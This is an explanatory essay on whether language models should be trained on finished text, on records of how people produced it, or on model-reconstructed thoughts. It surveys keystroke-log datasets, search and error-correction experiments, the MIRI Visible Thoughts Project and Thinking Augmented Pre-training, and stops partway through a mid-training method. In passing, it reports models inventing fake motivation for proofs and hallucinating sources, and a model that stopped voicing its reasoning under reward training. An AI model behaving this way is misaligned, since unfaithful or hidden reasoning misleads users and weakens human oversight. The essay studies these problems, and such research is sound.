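# Training language models on finished text or on records of how it was produced

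## What finished text leaves out

A language model learns to write by predicting text, and most of the text it learns from is finished work, such as articles, proofs and working code. Authors mostly do not release the drafts, deletions and dead ends that came before. Machine learning researchers disagree about how much a model loses as a result, and about what developers should do to make up the loss. Some of the debate's vocabulary comes from a much older field, the study of how people write.

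Take an invented sentence from a newspaper article about a city's traffic:

> In 2019 the old bridge carried 31,000 vehicles a day, a fifth fewer than before the tunnel opened.

A full record of the six minutes in which the journalist wrote it might look like this.

| Time | What the journalist did |
|---|---|
| 9:14:05 | Typed "The tunnel has emptied the old bridge." |
| 9:14:40 | Left the document and looked up the city's traffic counts: 39,000 vehicles a day in 2016, before the tunnel, and 31,000 in 2019 |
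| 9:18:50 | Deleted "emptied the old bridge" and typed "cut traffic on the old bridge by a fifth, to 31,000 vehicles a day in 2019" |
| 9:19:30 | Typed "But wasn't one lane closed that year?" |
| 9:19:50 | Deleted the question |
| 9:20:20 | Moved the count to the front and turned the tunnel from a cause into a date |

The finished sentence is accurate and rather careful. But a reader can't tell that the journalist began with a much stronger claim, or that a worry about a closed lane is probably why the sentence no longer presents the tunnel as a cause.

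A process record is any record that someone makes while the work is going on. Some kinds would preserve more of the table than others. A keystroke log is a time-stamped list of every key press, deletion and cursor movement in a writing session. It would contain the question about the lane, its deletion twenty seconds later and a four-minute gap, but a logger confined to the document would miss the traffic counts. Tian, Crossley and Van Waes (2025) published such logs for about 5,000 argumentative essays in *The KLiCKe Corpus*, and they concede that it is hard to match a given pattern of keystrokes to a given thought.

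A revision history is coarser because it records only the successive saved versions of a document or program. If the journalist's word processor saved at 9:15 and again at 9:21, the history contains the first claim and the final sentence but not the doubt that came between them. One writing session can pass through more than a hundred distinct states, according to *IRIS* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of software that lets writers explore their own document histories. Successive preprints of a paper are even further apart. That was one motive for *ScholaWrite* (2025), a dataset of keystrokes from academic authors over months of work on papers they later published.

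Neither sort of record contains the writer's reasons. To capture them, researchers use a think-aloud protocol, a transcript of what a person says when asked to voice their thoughts while working on a task. Here it might include "that's too strong, let me find the counts". Tian and colleagues warn that talking may disturb the thinking, and that asking the writer afterwards means relying on memory. Reconstructed thoughts, by contrast, are reasoning that a model or a person writes after the fact to fill in what might have led to a finished text. Someone with only the bridge sentence could plausibly write "I should compare 2019 with a year before the tunnel", but would be unlikely to come up with the lane.

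Real histories look much like the invented one. In *Sentence-Centric Modeling of the Writing Process*, Ulasik, Mahlow and Piotrowski (2025) followed single sentences through the keystroke logs of bachelor students writing in German. One student wrote that the career prospects of a degree programme were "exactly what I want to do in life". The student then worked on other parts of the text for 137 versions (a new version begins whenever the writer switches between, say, adding and deleting, or moves the cursor). After that, the student came back, deleted the clause, typed and deleted a single letter, and wrote that the prospects "are very appealing". The finished essay contains only the milder claim. The log records exactly when the student changed it, but not the reason.

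### Planning, wording and reviewing

Writing researchers also once worked mainly from final texts, but they turned towards the process in the decades around 1980. The account that became standard, published by Linda Flower and John Hayes in 1981, drew on think-aloud protocols and divided writing into planning, translating (putting ideas into words) and reviewing. Writers move back and forth between these activities rather than finishing each in turn. A writer who rereads a sentence may find that the plan was wrong, change the plan, and write new words to suit it, as the journalist did on finding the counts. *Exploitation and exploration in text evolution* (2023) therefore describes revision as repeated cycles of planning and translation. Ulasik and colleagues likewise describe writing as linear in time and non-linear in space, because a writer does one thing at a time but can do it anywhere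 in the document.

The three-way split is a working vocabulary. *Modeling and Remodeling Writing*, Hayes's later revision of the model, removed planning and reviewing as separate processes, along with the "monitor" that controlled switching between them. But Zhou and colleagues still use the 1981 categories to sort keystrokes.

The biologist Peter Medawar argued in a BBC talk, *Is the scientific paper a fraud?* (Medawar, 1964), that the standard research paper puts the thinking in the wrong order. He objected to the convention by which a results section presents observations as if the scientist had expected nothing, and a discussion section then asks whether they mean anything. He had no complaint about the facts in papers. In practice, he said, a scientist starts from a guess, which decides which experiments to run and which observations count as relevant. Medawar admitted to some exaggeration,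 and he was defending Karl Popper's philosophical view of discovery without a study of working scientists to support it. If he was even roughly right, though, a model that learns from papers gets a misleading picture of how the work went, as well as an incomplete one.

A finished proof can leave out how it was found. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. A line turns about one point of a finite set until it touches another point, which becomes the new pivot, and so on for ever. Contestants had to show that some starting line will use every point as a pivot infinitely often. The proof takes a few sentences and no advanced knowledge, yet only a handful of contestants found it. It begins by choosing a line that splits the points into two roughly equal groups, but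 the reason for that choice becomes clear only near the end, so nobody could write the opening without already having the whole idea. According to Xiang and colleagues, most contestants tried standard tools that led nowhere, and those who succeeded did so by drawing and experimenting. The proof is easy to find online, but they say there is almost no discussion of why the standard tools fail.

### Training on the finished text alone

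To see why this might matter to a model, one needs to know what the model does with a text. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, consists of next-token prediction. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Software cuts a large body of text into tokens, y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, and at each position the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the token that did come next, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make that token a little more probable. In symbols, training tries to make this sum as small as possible, on average over the training data:

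−Σₜ log p(yₜ₊₁ | y₁, …, yₜ)

The vertical bar means "given". With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 if the model assigned the right token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it assigned one in a hundred.

The journalist took four minutes to find the number that follows "In 2019 the old bridge carried". The model has to predict that number immediately from the preceding words, with about as much computation as it uses to predict "the", and nothing in the text prompts it to look anything up.

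Xiang and colleagues give the mathematical example of evaluating (x² − 1)(x + 1)/(x³ − x) − 1/x at x = π, which simplifies to 1. They report that leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude, never got it right when they answered immediately. Models do far better on such questions with a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, because each written step gives them more computation and something to build on. Models have improved greatly since, but they still gain computation by writing out the steps.

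Some notation makes the loss easier to state. Let X be the finished text and Z the unrecorded process behind it: everything looked up, tried, doubted and dropped. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, use these letters, and treat web text as the compressed end product of a much longer train of thought. The probability that a given process occurs and yields a given text is p(Z)p(X|Z). The probability of the text alone is the sum of this over every process that might have produced it:

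p(X) = Σ_Z p(Z) p(X|Z)

Training on X alone means fitting the left-hand side. The model gets credit for the total and never for the way the total divides.

Suppose, as a toy example with probabilities far larger than real ones, that journalists arrive at the bridge sentence by only two routes. Sixty per cent check the counts, and 2% of them write this exact sentence. The other 40% write from memory, and 0.5% of them write it. Then p(X) = 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.005 = 0.014. If instead half check and half write from memory, with rates of 2% and 0.8%, p(X) is still 0.014. But the chance that the author of the sentence checked the figure is 86% in the first case and 71% in the second. A model could match p(X) perfectly without having any information about which case is true.

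A single sentence gives a model the least evidence of whether a figure was checked or recalled from memory. Across millions of articles, checked figures will tend to agree with one another and recalled figures will vary more, so a model that had learned the difference would predict better. Xiang and colleagues state more generally that to predict text well, a model has to do some implicit reasoning in its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to a prediction. So training on finished text does not prevent a model from learning about how the text was produced. But it never tests the model on that process directly, and how much the model works out unaided is an empirical question.

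The contents of Z also depend on the data. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, start from questions paired only with final answers, so Z is the worked solution. They write the probability of an answer as a sum over all possible worked solutions, each weighted by how likely the model is to produce it. Xiang and colleagues start from textbooks that print the worked solution, so the solution is part of the finished text, X, and Z is the search that found it.

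### Two uses of the word "process"

Two different kinds of training are called learning from process, and people often cite evidence about one when arguing about the other.

One way to use a record of work is imitation, in which a developer trains a model to predict the record token by token, as with any other text. *Modeling Student Learning with 3.8 Million Program Traces* (Ross and Srivastava, 2025) did this with the successive versions of programs that students wrote while learning to code. Developers can use such records in pretraining or in fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. One kind of record is a reasoning trace, a sequence of reasoning steps written by a person or a model and used as training data. Training on traces from another model, usually a stronger one, is a form of distillation, which means training one model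 on the outputs of another.

The other is process supervision, which rewards or corrects the individual steps of a model's reasoning. The model attempts a problem in its own way, a person or program grades each step, and training makes well-graded steps more likely. Outcome supervision rewards or corrects only the final answer. Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the two sixes. Outcome supervision rewards the attempt because the answer is right, but under process supervision the grader marks down the invalid step.

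A model can be trained on records of how work was produced without process supervision, or the other way around. Nobody had to grade the steps of Ross and Srivastava's students, who made many mistakes that a model imitating them well will reproduce. Process supervision needs a grader but no record of anyone's work. A gain in mathematics from grading steps therefore does not show that keystroke logs would make good training data, and a failure of keystroke logs would not count against grading steps.

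Faithfulness and calibration both concern whether a model's account of itself can be trusted. Faithfulness is the degree to which stated reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer. A model that recalls a result from its training data and then writes out a derivation it never relied on is unfaithful, even if every line is correct. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given at 70% are right 70% of the time. Training on doubts and corrections does not necessarily improve either, since a model can learn to write "wait, was a lane closed?" as a turn of phrase.

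The most direct way to capture what finished text leaves out is to log people while they work. Meta tried this with its own staff but suspended the programme in 2026 after workers protested and a leak exposed the data inside the company (Business Standard, *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*, 2026). Ruan and colleagues would instead reconstruct the missing material from existing texts. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) also takes this approach, adding model-written "thinking trajectories" to ordinary training text in experiments of up to 100 billion tokens.

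The remaining position is that models don't need to learn the human process behind a text. Developers can instead give a model problems whose answers a program can check and reward it for right answers. The model can then develop any method that works, whether or not a person has ever used it. This approach had its early successes in mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check.

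## The case for recording people at work

Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) argue in *Stream of Search (SoS)* that language models are in much the same position as someone who has seen only correct solutions, never a mistake or a recovery from one. Someone who learned that way might conclude that people solve problems in one pass.

Those who want to record people at work say that finished text hides four things a learner needs: the search that led to an answer, the recovery from errors, the source of the author's knowledge, and the author's doubts. The evidence is fairly good for search and recovery and thin for doubt. Nearly all of it comes from records that a program or another model generated, which limits how far it supports recording people in particular.

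### Search and dead ends

How much a solution hides depends on how hard the problem was. Xiang and colleagues, who supplied the windmill example, point out that a textbook solution to a school algebra exercise lists more or less the steps a student would take to find it. A model that imitates the solution picks up the method too. For a hard problem they write the history like this:

q → z₁ → … → z_K → (s₁, …, sₙ, a)

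Here q is the question, s₁ to sₙ are the printed steps, a is the answer, and the z's are the solver's unprinted thoughts. A model that learns to write s₁ straight after q is learning to skip the thoughts that every solver had before writing s₁.

Some mathematicians make the same complaint about their own literature. *Data for Mathematical Copilots* (Frieder, Bayer and colleagues, 2024) partly blames journals, which accept proofs for being correct and limit their length, so mathematicians condense them. The paper calls for datasets of "motivated proofs", an idea from the mathematician George Pólya, which make clear where each step came from.

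One example is Cantor's theorem, which says that no function f from a set X to the subsets of X can reach every subset. The usual proof names a particular subset, made up of every x that does not belong to f(x), and checks that f misses it. The check is easy, but the proof doesn't explain how anyone thought of the subset. The motivated proof treats the subset as an unknown, {x : P(x)}, where P is a property still to be found. For every y in X, this set must differ from f(y), so some element has to belong to one and not the other. Few elements have been named, so y itself is a natural one to try. It belongs to exactly one of the two sets if P(y) is true exactly when y is not in f(y). P(x) can therefore be the property that x is not in f(x), which gives the same subset as the usual proof.

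Frieder and colleagues asked two then-current models, o1-preview and Llama 3.2, for motivated proofs of five results. The motivation was often fake. On Cantor's theorem, o1-preview introduced the crucial step with "An important question arises", and Llama deduced two contradictory claims before producing the right subset anyway. The models seem to have remembered the result and made up a route to it. The trial was tiny, and Frieder and colleagues call it preliminary. They also concede that formal checking and clever search may be enough for simply producing proofs. Models have become far better at proving theorems since then, so the argument now rests more on their other aim, helping mathematicians understand results and find new ones.

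*Stream of Search* tested the general claim in a controlled experiment with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Gandhi and colleagues had simple programs search for solutions to 500,000 such problems and wrote out each search as text, including the dead ends. Only about 57% of the searches (285,000) succeeded. They then trained two 250-million-parameter models from scratch for the same number of steps. One learned from all the searches, including the failed ones, and the other learned from only the best path for each of the 500,000 problems, so the second model saw far more correct solutions. On new problems, the model trained on searches solved 51.27% and the other solved 25.73%.

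That gap is big, but the comparison was not quite fair, because a model that has learned to search writes many attempts before it stops, while a model that has learned clean solutions writes one. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) gave both kinds of model the same amount of computation by letting the clean-solution model produce many independent answers and counting a success if any was right. The clean-solution model then did better on Countdown, but the model trained on searches did better on hard Sudoku puzzles, which had only about 20 of the 81 cells filled in.

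Qin and colleagues found two reasons for the reversal on Countdown. The search-trained model had learned to imitate the program that made its data, and tended to do poorly on the same problems. It also wrote out steps that it could have done without writing them down. When they cut one step from each written search, the model did about as well as the competing model. Making it larger did not help, because its performance was already close to the limit imposed by its training data.

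The result changed again when Qin and colleagues trained both Countdown models further by rewarding correct answers. The search-trained model rose to nearly 70%, well above the 57% reached by the program it had learned from. The other model improved on its first attempt, but its attempts became so similar that extra ones helped little. Search records may therefore be a good starting point for further training even if imitating them alone works poorly.

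*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with ordinary pretrained models. Two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, received identical reward training on Countdown. Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%. Qwen already checked its work and backtracked before this training, while Llama mostly did not. After some training on examples of backtracking, Llama improved as much as Qwen did. Examples that ended in wrong answers worked just as well, but placeholder text of the same length did not help. This is good evidence that a model needs some earlier exposure to the behaviour, but it doesn't show that the examples must come from people, since another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote them.

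### Recovery from error

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) observe in *Physics of Language Models* that internet articles almost never contain a wrong sentence followed immediately by its correction, because authors delete the mistakes they notice. But a model writing out a solution can't delete a wrong step, so it can only recover by writing a correction.

To test whether examples of correction would help, Ye and colleagues used school-style arithmetic problems generated by a program. Each problem defines quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of backpacks in each room of a school. The typical mistake is to start on a quantity before working out the ones it depends on. In some of the training data, they inserted this mistake at random, followed by a marker meaning "go back" and then the correct step. They kept the total number of tokens fixed, so training data with more mistakes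 contained fewer problems.

The models with mistakes in their training data did better. Their training problems needed at most 15 operations. On problems needing 23, accuracy rose from 78% to 94% with an error rate of one half. More mistakes generally helped, at least up to that rate. Models trained this way mostly don't make constant mistakes themselves, because even at an error rate of one in five, a correct step is still the most likely next thing to write. Models trained at that rate went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average.

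Ye and colleagues also tested whether models that could detect a mistake could correct it. They trained a small detector on the internal activations of models that had seen only correct solutions. The detector could tell with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to be worked out, and it caught about 60% of the cases where a model had just started on the wrong quantity. The activations therefore often contained information about the mistake, but using the detector to send the model back for another try raised accuracy only from 78% to 80%. Fine-tuning a small number of parameters could not teach the models to correct mistakes either, while full fine-tuning could but took about as much compute as pretraining again.

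Two follow-ups were closer to practical work. *RetrySQL* (2025) applied the same method to models that turn questions into database queries, and these models wrote correct queries more often than models trained on error-free data. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) studied a "blind spot" in which models often fail to correct errors in their own output that they would correct in a user's. Fine-tuning on traces that contained errors and corrections reduced the blind spot by 76%, and traces from outside mathematics also helped with mathematics.

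That appears to contradict the finding that correction is hard to add later. A likely explanation is that fine-tuning can bring out an existing skill more easily than it can create a new one. The models in *Self-Correction Bench* had already been trained on web text, with whatever corrections it contains, while Ye and colleagues' models had been trained without any.

One of Ye and colleagues' results is awkward for anyone hoping to record people. They also made fake mistakes by copying a random later step of the solution into the wrong place and then "correcting" it. These worked nearly as well as the carefully designed mistakes and took almost no effort to produce. The best reply is that a program can insert only the kinds of mistake its designer has thought of. Moving sentences around in the bridge article, for example, would never produce the discovery that the tunnel might not have caused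 the fall in traffic.

### Where the author got it

The journalist's figure of 31,000 vehicles came from the city's traffic counts. A model that has learned to write such sentences will supply a number whether or not it has a source. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) showed that the model then treats the number it wrote as evidence, even if the number is wrong.

Their argument needs only a very small example. An expert has to answer a question whose answer is either A or B, each equally likely. The expert looks it up in a reliable book and writes only "the answer is A" or "the answer is B". Let θ stand for the true answer, which the book gives, and w for what the expert writes. Then:

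P(θ = A) = P(θ = B) = ½

P(w = A | θ = A) = 1 and P(w = A | θ = B) = 0

Somebody who reads "the answer is A" can use Bayes' rule to work out how likely it is that A is correct:

P(θ = A | w = A) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The expert writes "the answer is A" only when the book gives that answer. A model trained on many such texts therefore learns that whatever follows "the answer is A" will be consistent with A.

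Now let the model do the writing. It has no book, so it writes A as often as experts do, which is half the time. Suppose it writes A. To continue, it applies what it has learned to the text so far, and that gives A a probability of 1. But this time the sentence came from what amounts to a coin toss, which had no connection with the book. In the notation of causal inference, do(w = A) means that something from outside the usual process set w to A. The correct calculation is:

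P(θ = A | do(w = A)) = P(θ = A) = ½

The model treats as certain a claim that has an even chance of being wrong. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. It is caused by a confounder, or hidden common cause. Here the confounder is the book's contents, which determined both what the expert wrote and what came next in the text.

Suppose instead that the expert's texts record the look-up, as in "Checking the book. It gives A. The answer is A." A model trained on these can write the first sentence without knowing anything. If it has access to the book, the entry (call it r) then arrives from outside, and the model copies it. With the entry in view, it makes no difference whether the expert or the model wrote the final sentence:

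P(θ = A | r = A, w = A) = P(θ = A | r = A, do(w = A)) = 1

| Situation | Chance that the writer puts "A" | Probability the model then gives to A | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert writes, model reads | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| Model writes, with no look-up | ½ | 1 | ½ |
| Model writes, after the book has returned A | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last row depends on having a real book to consult. A model without one can write "It gives A" as easily as "The answer is A", and then the same fault appears one sentence earlier. Records of people looking things up should therefore be most useful for training models that can look things up themselves. They might well encourage models that can't to invent sources.

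More finished text would not solve the problem. Even if a dataset contained every possible sequence of moves, each sequence would still leave out something the expert knew. Ortega and colleagues write that "imitation requires knowing the reasons behind actions".

In one example, a gambling machine has five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%, and an expert who knows the best arm chooses it 60% of the time. An imitator that treated its own earlier choices as if the expert had made them settled on a wrong arm in two runs out of three, while one that learned only from the payouts found the best arm in all three.

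Ortega and colleagues say that the error is small when the text already reveals most of the hidden information. A model trained on a thousand articles that state a fact doesn't have to guess it either. Authors also often name their sources. If the journalist had written "according to the city's traffic counts", part of the look-up would have appeared in the article. The argument is strongest for particular, rarely repeated facts that an author checked but did not attribute.

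Recording is not the only solution either. Ortega and colleagues propose that an expert respond to the model's own attempts by showing what the expert would have done next at each point. The model then learns what should follow from its own words, including its guesses. But this method requires an expert to be available during training, while training on a log does not.

### Expressed doubt

The finished sentence about the bridge couldn't teach anyone how to ask whether a lane had been closed. If authors usually settle or delete their doubts before they publish, a model trained on finished text has few examples of how people sound when they are unsure halfway through their work.

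The detector experiment gives this some support. When models that had read only correct solutions made mistakes, there was often a sign of it in their activations, but nothing in their training text had taught them to put it into words. *RetrySQL* suggests that a model can learn to do so. Its models were on average much less confident about the tokens just before the "go back" marker than about those just after it, so the marker tended to appear where the model was uncertain and was more than a learned phrase. But this evidence covers only a single marker in database queries, not specific doubts like "wasn't one lane closed that year?".

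Rewarding a model for right answers doesn't reliably preserve the doubts it states. Early in its reward training on Countdown, Qwen wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Gandhi and colleagues report that it later tried one combination after another, without comment, until one worked. Its accuracy had gone up, but a person reading along would have learned less about its reasoning.

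### The Visible Thoughts Project

Some people wanted to train models on records of human thinking solely so that they could read the models' thinking. In November 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, announced the Visible Thoughts Project to find out whether a model would become easier to understand if it learned to produce its thoughts as well as its text (MIRI, 2021). Many proposals for keeping AI safe assume that people will be able to inspect a system's thinking, for example to catch early signs of deception, and the project was meant to gather evidence on whether that was realistic.

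The chosen task was a text adventure, in which a dungeon master makes up a story in response to a player's actions. Authors would write down the dungeon master's thoughts at each step. In MIRI's sample, the player hears a shout at a magical academy. The thoughts record that a student named Morven has just found a zombie, and that the player's roommate recognises Morven's voice but doesn't know about the zombie. The player reads only the roommate's worried guess that Morven might set the academy on fire.

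MIRI insisted that the dungeon master's thoughts should help construct the story, not explain it afterwards. Authors could even include moments when the dungeon master saw no way forward and had to back up. If a model trained on such runs really used its thoughts, somebody who disliked its story could change the story by editing the thoughts. Trying this would be a stronger test of whether the model used its thoughts than asking whether they sounded sensible.

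The plan was to collect 10 runs and then about 100 more, each of about 1,000 steps and 300,000 words, most of them thoughts. MIRI offered $20,000 for each of the first 10 and $1 million for the next 100. It estimated that 100 runs would take 20 author-years and total 30 million words, a tiny amount for pretraining. Nate Soares, who wrote the announcement, wanted the evidence even though he had little hope for safety plans that depend on readable thoughts and thought GPT-3 might be unable to use the data at all.

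MIRI had an acceptable partial run by January 2022, stopped recruiting writers in October 2023 and closed the project in May 2024. MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that MIRI had hoped for a new kind of dataset and for someone who could build an organisation around it, and that "neither hope played out". The field had also changed by then, and a dataset that would have been useful in 2022 was not necessarily worth finishing two years later.

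The planned experiment tells us little about whether visible thoughts work, because its dataset never arrived. But the attempt suggests that getting skilled people to write down their thinking is expensive, since a million dollars was not enough to get a hundred runs written before the research had changed.

### Doesn't the web already have this?

The obvious objection to recording people at work is that models may already have read enough unfinished work online. People ask for help on forums and post failed attempts, lecturers talk through problems, and programmers publish the history of their code one change (or "commit") at a time.

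Frieder and colleagues accept that pretraining data includes question-and-answer sites, blogs and teaching material, but they argue that the quality of this material is hard to judge or control, so a model gets only a weak signal from it. They suggest transcribing existing lectures, seminars and panel discussions before anyone tries to follow research projects from start to finish. They also point to videos in which Timothy Gowers, a co-author, narrates his thinking while solving competition problems.

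Gandhi and colleagues used a model to examine 200,000 documents sampled from two collections of mathematical web text, and found that checking and backtracking were infrequent, even though both collections were built for mathematical reasoning. They then trained Llama further on web mathematics filtered to contain more of these behaviours. After that, Llama improved as much as Qwen did when trained with rewards.

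I think this result helps the objectors at least as much as it helps the recorders.

The useful material was scarce, but for one small model and one game, finding more of it was enough and nobody had to record people.

Filtering can't supply what people never posted. A forum reply is usually a small piece of finished text, which its author may have rewritten before posting. Lecturers mostly know the answer before they start. A commit often contains working code without the earlier versions that failed. The web therefore probably contains more of the problems that people got stuck on badly enough to ask about than of the small checks and changes of mind that they settled alone, such as the four minutes the journalist spent on the traffic counts.

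## The case for reconstructing the missing thoughts

A careful reader of a research paper works out why each claim follows, supplies background the authors took for granted, and ends up with a rough version of the reasoning behind the text. Ruan and colleagues suggest this may be one reason people learn so much from so little text, while language models need a large share of the web. They want models to learn in a similar way, by inferring thoughts that could have led to each passage and training on the passage and the thoughts together.

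Reconstructing the missing thoughts with a model avoids the expense that MIRI ran into, because nobody has to hire writers. A model can add thoughts to any existing text, including text whose authors are dead. The idea also appeals to developers who expect to run out of good text before they run out of computing power, since it produces more training material from the same documents.

### A thought for each passage

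Ruan and colleagues split each document at sentence boundaries into passages, typically about eight sentences long. They gave a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, each passage along with the three before it, and asked for the background knowledge and reasoning that might have led from the earlier passages to the new one. One of the documents explains principal component analysis, a statistical method for summarising data with many variables. Its author tells readers to shift the data so that the average is zero, but says little more than that the step is necessary. GPT-4o-mini's reason was that without the shift, the method would partly measure where the data is centred instead of how it spreads.

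A single model then learns two tasks from these pairs of thought and passage. For each pair, the training program randomly puts the thought before or after the passage, with equal probability. When the thought comes first, the model learns p(Z,X), the probability of a thought and a passage occurring together, and so practices thinking before writing. When the passage comes first, the model learns q(Z|X), the probability of a thought given the passage, and so practices guessing what lay behind a text. A marker indicates which task the model is doing, and the rest is ordinary next-token prediction.

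The letter q signals an approximation. In principle p(Z,X) already determines how likely each thought is once the passage is known:

p(Z|X) = p(Z,X) / Σ_Z′ p(Z′,X)

But the sum runs over every thought anyone could write down, so nobody can compute it. Instead, the model learns to estimate the result directly.

Ruan and colleagues tested the method on TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model with no special training in mathematics. They gave it 480 million tokens of mathematical web pages and trained it for 8 billion tokens in total, so it saw the pages several times. The tests were MATH, a set of competition problems, and GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

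| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The web pages alone, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| 8 billion tokens of similar pages, without repeats | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| Paraphrases of the pages with reasoning steps written in | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| The pages with reconstructed thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% |

These scores are very low by current standards, but they differ greatly. Adding thoughts to a small collection of pages helped more than supplying nearly seventeen times as many new pages.

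### Letting the model write its own thoughts

A model that learns only from GPT-4o-mini's thoughts is unlikely to get far beyond what GPT-4o-mini can explain, so Ruan and colleagues built a loop in which the model writes thoughts for its own training. The loop is a form of expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method that alternates between guessing hidden quantities and refitting the model to the guesses.

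The loop starts with a small amount of help. TinyLlama trains on 240 million tokens of text with thoughts by GPT-4o-mini, which is enough for it to learn both jobs. It then moves to a separate collection of 1.92 billion tokens and writes four candidate thoughts for each passage. Each candidate gets a weight:

w = p(Z,X) / q(Z|X) = p(Z) × p(X|Z) / q(Z|X)

The weight is high if the thought was natural to have before the passage, p(Z), and makes the passage easy to predict, p(X|Z). Dividing by q(Z|X) lowers the weight of thoughts that are easy to come up with after reading the passage.

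Suppose the passage is the sentence about the old bridge, and the article has just described the opening of the tunnel. The numbers below are invented and much larger than real ones.

| Candidate thought | p(Z) | p(X\|Z) | q(Z\|X) | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Show the change by comparing a year after the tunnel with one before" | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.30 | 0.0002 | 25% |
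| "About 39,000 before and 31,000 in 2019, so a fifth less" | 0.0002 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.0004 | 50% |
| "The old bridge carried 31,000 a day in 2019, a fifth fewer than before" | 0.00005 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.0001 | 12.5% |
| "Old bridges need regular repairs" | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 12.5% |

The weights add up to 0.0008, and each candidate's chance of selection is its share of that total. The calculation has the largest share. The near-copy predicts the sentence best, but hardly anyone would have had that thought beforehand, and it was the easiest candidate to produce afterwards. The remark about repairs is an easy thought to have but barely helps predict what comes next.

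The program picks one candidate at random, according to these probabilities, and attaches it to the passage. Once every passage has a thought, a fresh copy of TinyLlama trains on the whole collection, and that copy writes the candidates for the next round.

Since p(Z,X) = p(X) × p(Z|X), the weight also equals p(X) × p(Z|X)/q(Z|X), and p(X) is the same for all four candidates. So the weights only correct for disagreement between the model's guesses about thoughts, q(Z|X), and its own p(Z|X). If the two matched exactly, every candidate would get the same weight and the selection would be random. The author's words constrain the process, because a thought has to make those particular words more likely, but no information about the author's thinking enters at any point.

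Accuracy on MATH rose for about three rounds of the loop, and the resulting models beat models trained on the raw text alone, including some given the same total amount of training. The gains had levelled off by the fourth round, although models that were then fine-tuned on MATH problems still improved in that round. Ruan and colleagues also tried one, two, four and eight candidates per passage, and more candidates gave better models.

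On GSM8K, however, scores without fine-tuning fell from round to round, though they stayed above those of the models trained on raw text. Ruan and colleagues suspect that training on so much mathematical text had made the models worse at understanding the everyday language of the word problems. The decline disappeared after fine-tuning.

### Thoughts after the document

*Thinking Augmented Pre-training*, from Microsoft Research, uses a much simpler procedure, with no passages, weights or rounds. An existing model is given a document and prompted to write the thoughts of an expert analysing it. The training program then puts those thoughts after the document. They are therefore the thoughts of an imagined reader, not the author.

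The paper's main example is a web page stating that 890 is the largest positive whole number n for which n³ + 100 is divisible by n + 10. A small model can do little with that number except memorise it. The added thoughts work through the algebra, which comes down to this:

n³ + 100 = (n + 10)(n² − 10n + 100) − 900

If n + 10 divides the left-hand side, it must also divide 900. The largest number that divides 900 is 900, so n = 890. Each of these steps is far easier to predict than the answer alone. The thoughts come too late to help the model predict "890" in the original sentence, so any benefit must come from learning a method that also works on other problems.

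The researchers trained two models with 8 billion parameters from scratch, one on ordinary web text and the other on text with thoughts added by another model, Qwen3-8B. Each was trained on 100 billion tokens. The model trained with thoughts scored 50.1% on GSM8K and 21.8% on MATH, compared with 19.2% and 9.1% for the model trained on ordinary text. It scored higher even though thoughts took up most of its tokens, leaving room for only about a third as many documents.

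Averaged over five tests, the model with thoughts scored 43.9%, close to the 46.8% of Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had trained on 150 times as many tokens. It did better than Llama in mathematics but much worse on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where it scored 46.7% against Llama's 57.6%. That is roughly what one would expect, since adding thoughts to a document does not supply the facts in other documents.

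The paper reports that thoughts make pretraining three times as data-efficient, so a model reaches the same performance with a third of the training tokens. This doesn't count the computation used to write the thoughts, roughly 20,000 GPU-hours. Training an 8-billion-parameter model took about a week on 32 newer GPUs, or some 5,400 GPU-hours. A developer could reuse the thoughts for many models, but for a single model the saving in computation is much smaller than the threefold figure suggests, if there is any.

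The case for the method is stronger when text is scarce. In another experiment, both models had only 10 billion tokens of original documents and were trained for 40 billion tokens. The plain model made about four passes through its documents and averaged 16.6% on the same five tests, while the model with thoughts made about one pass through its material and averaged 32.6%.

### Mid-training and revision

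*Thinking Augmented Pre-training* does not test whether a thought is useful before a model learns to imitate it. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) added a test of usefulness during mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final fine-tuning. A large model, gpt-oss-120b, first inserted thoughts into ordinary text wherever they seemed to belong, and Llama-3-8B learned to imitate the result. Llama then saw only the beginning of a text, wrote its own thoughts and continued the text. It earned a reward if gpt-oss-120b judged that the continuation matched the real one well enough.

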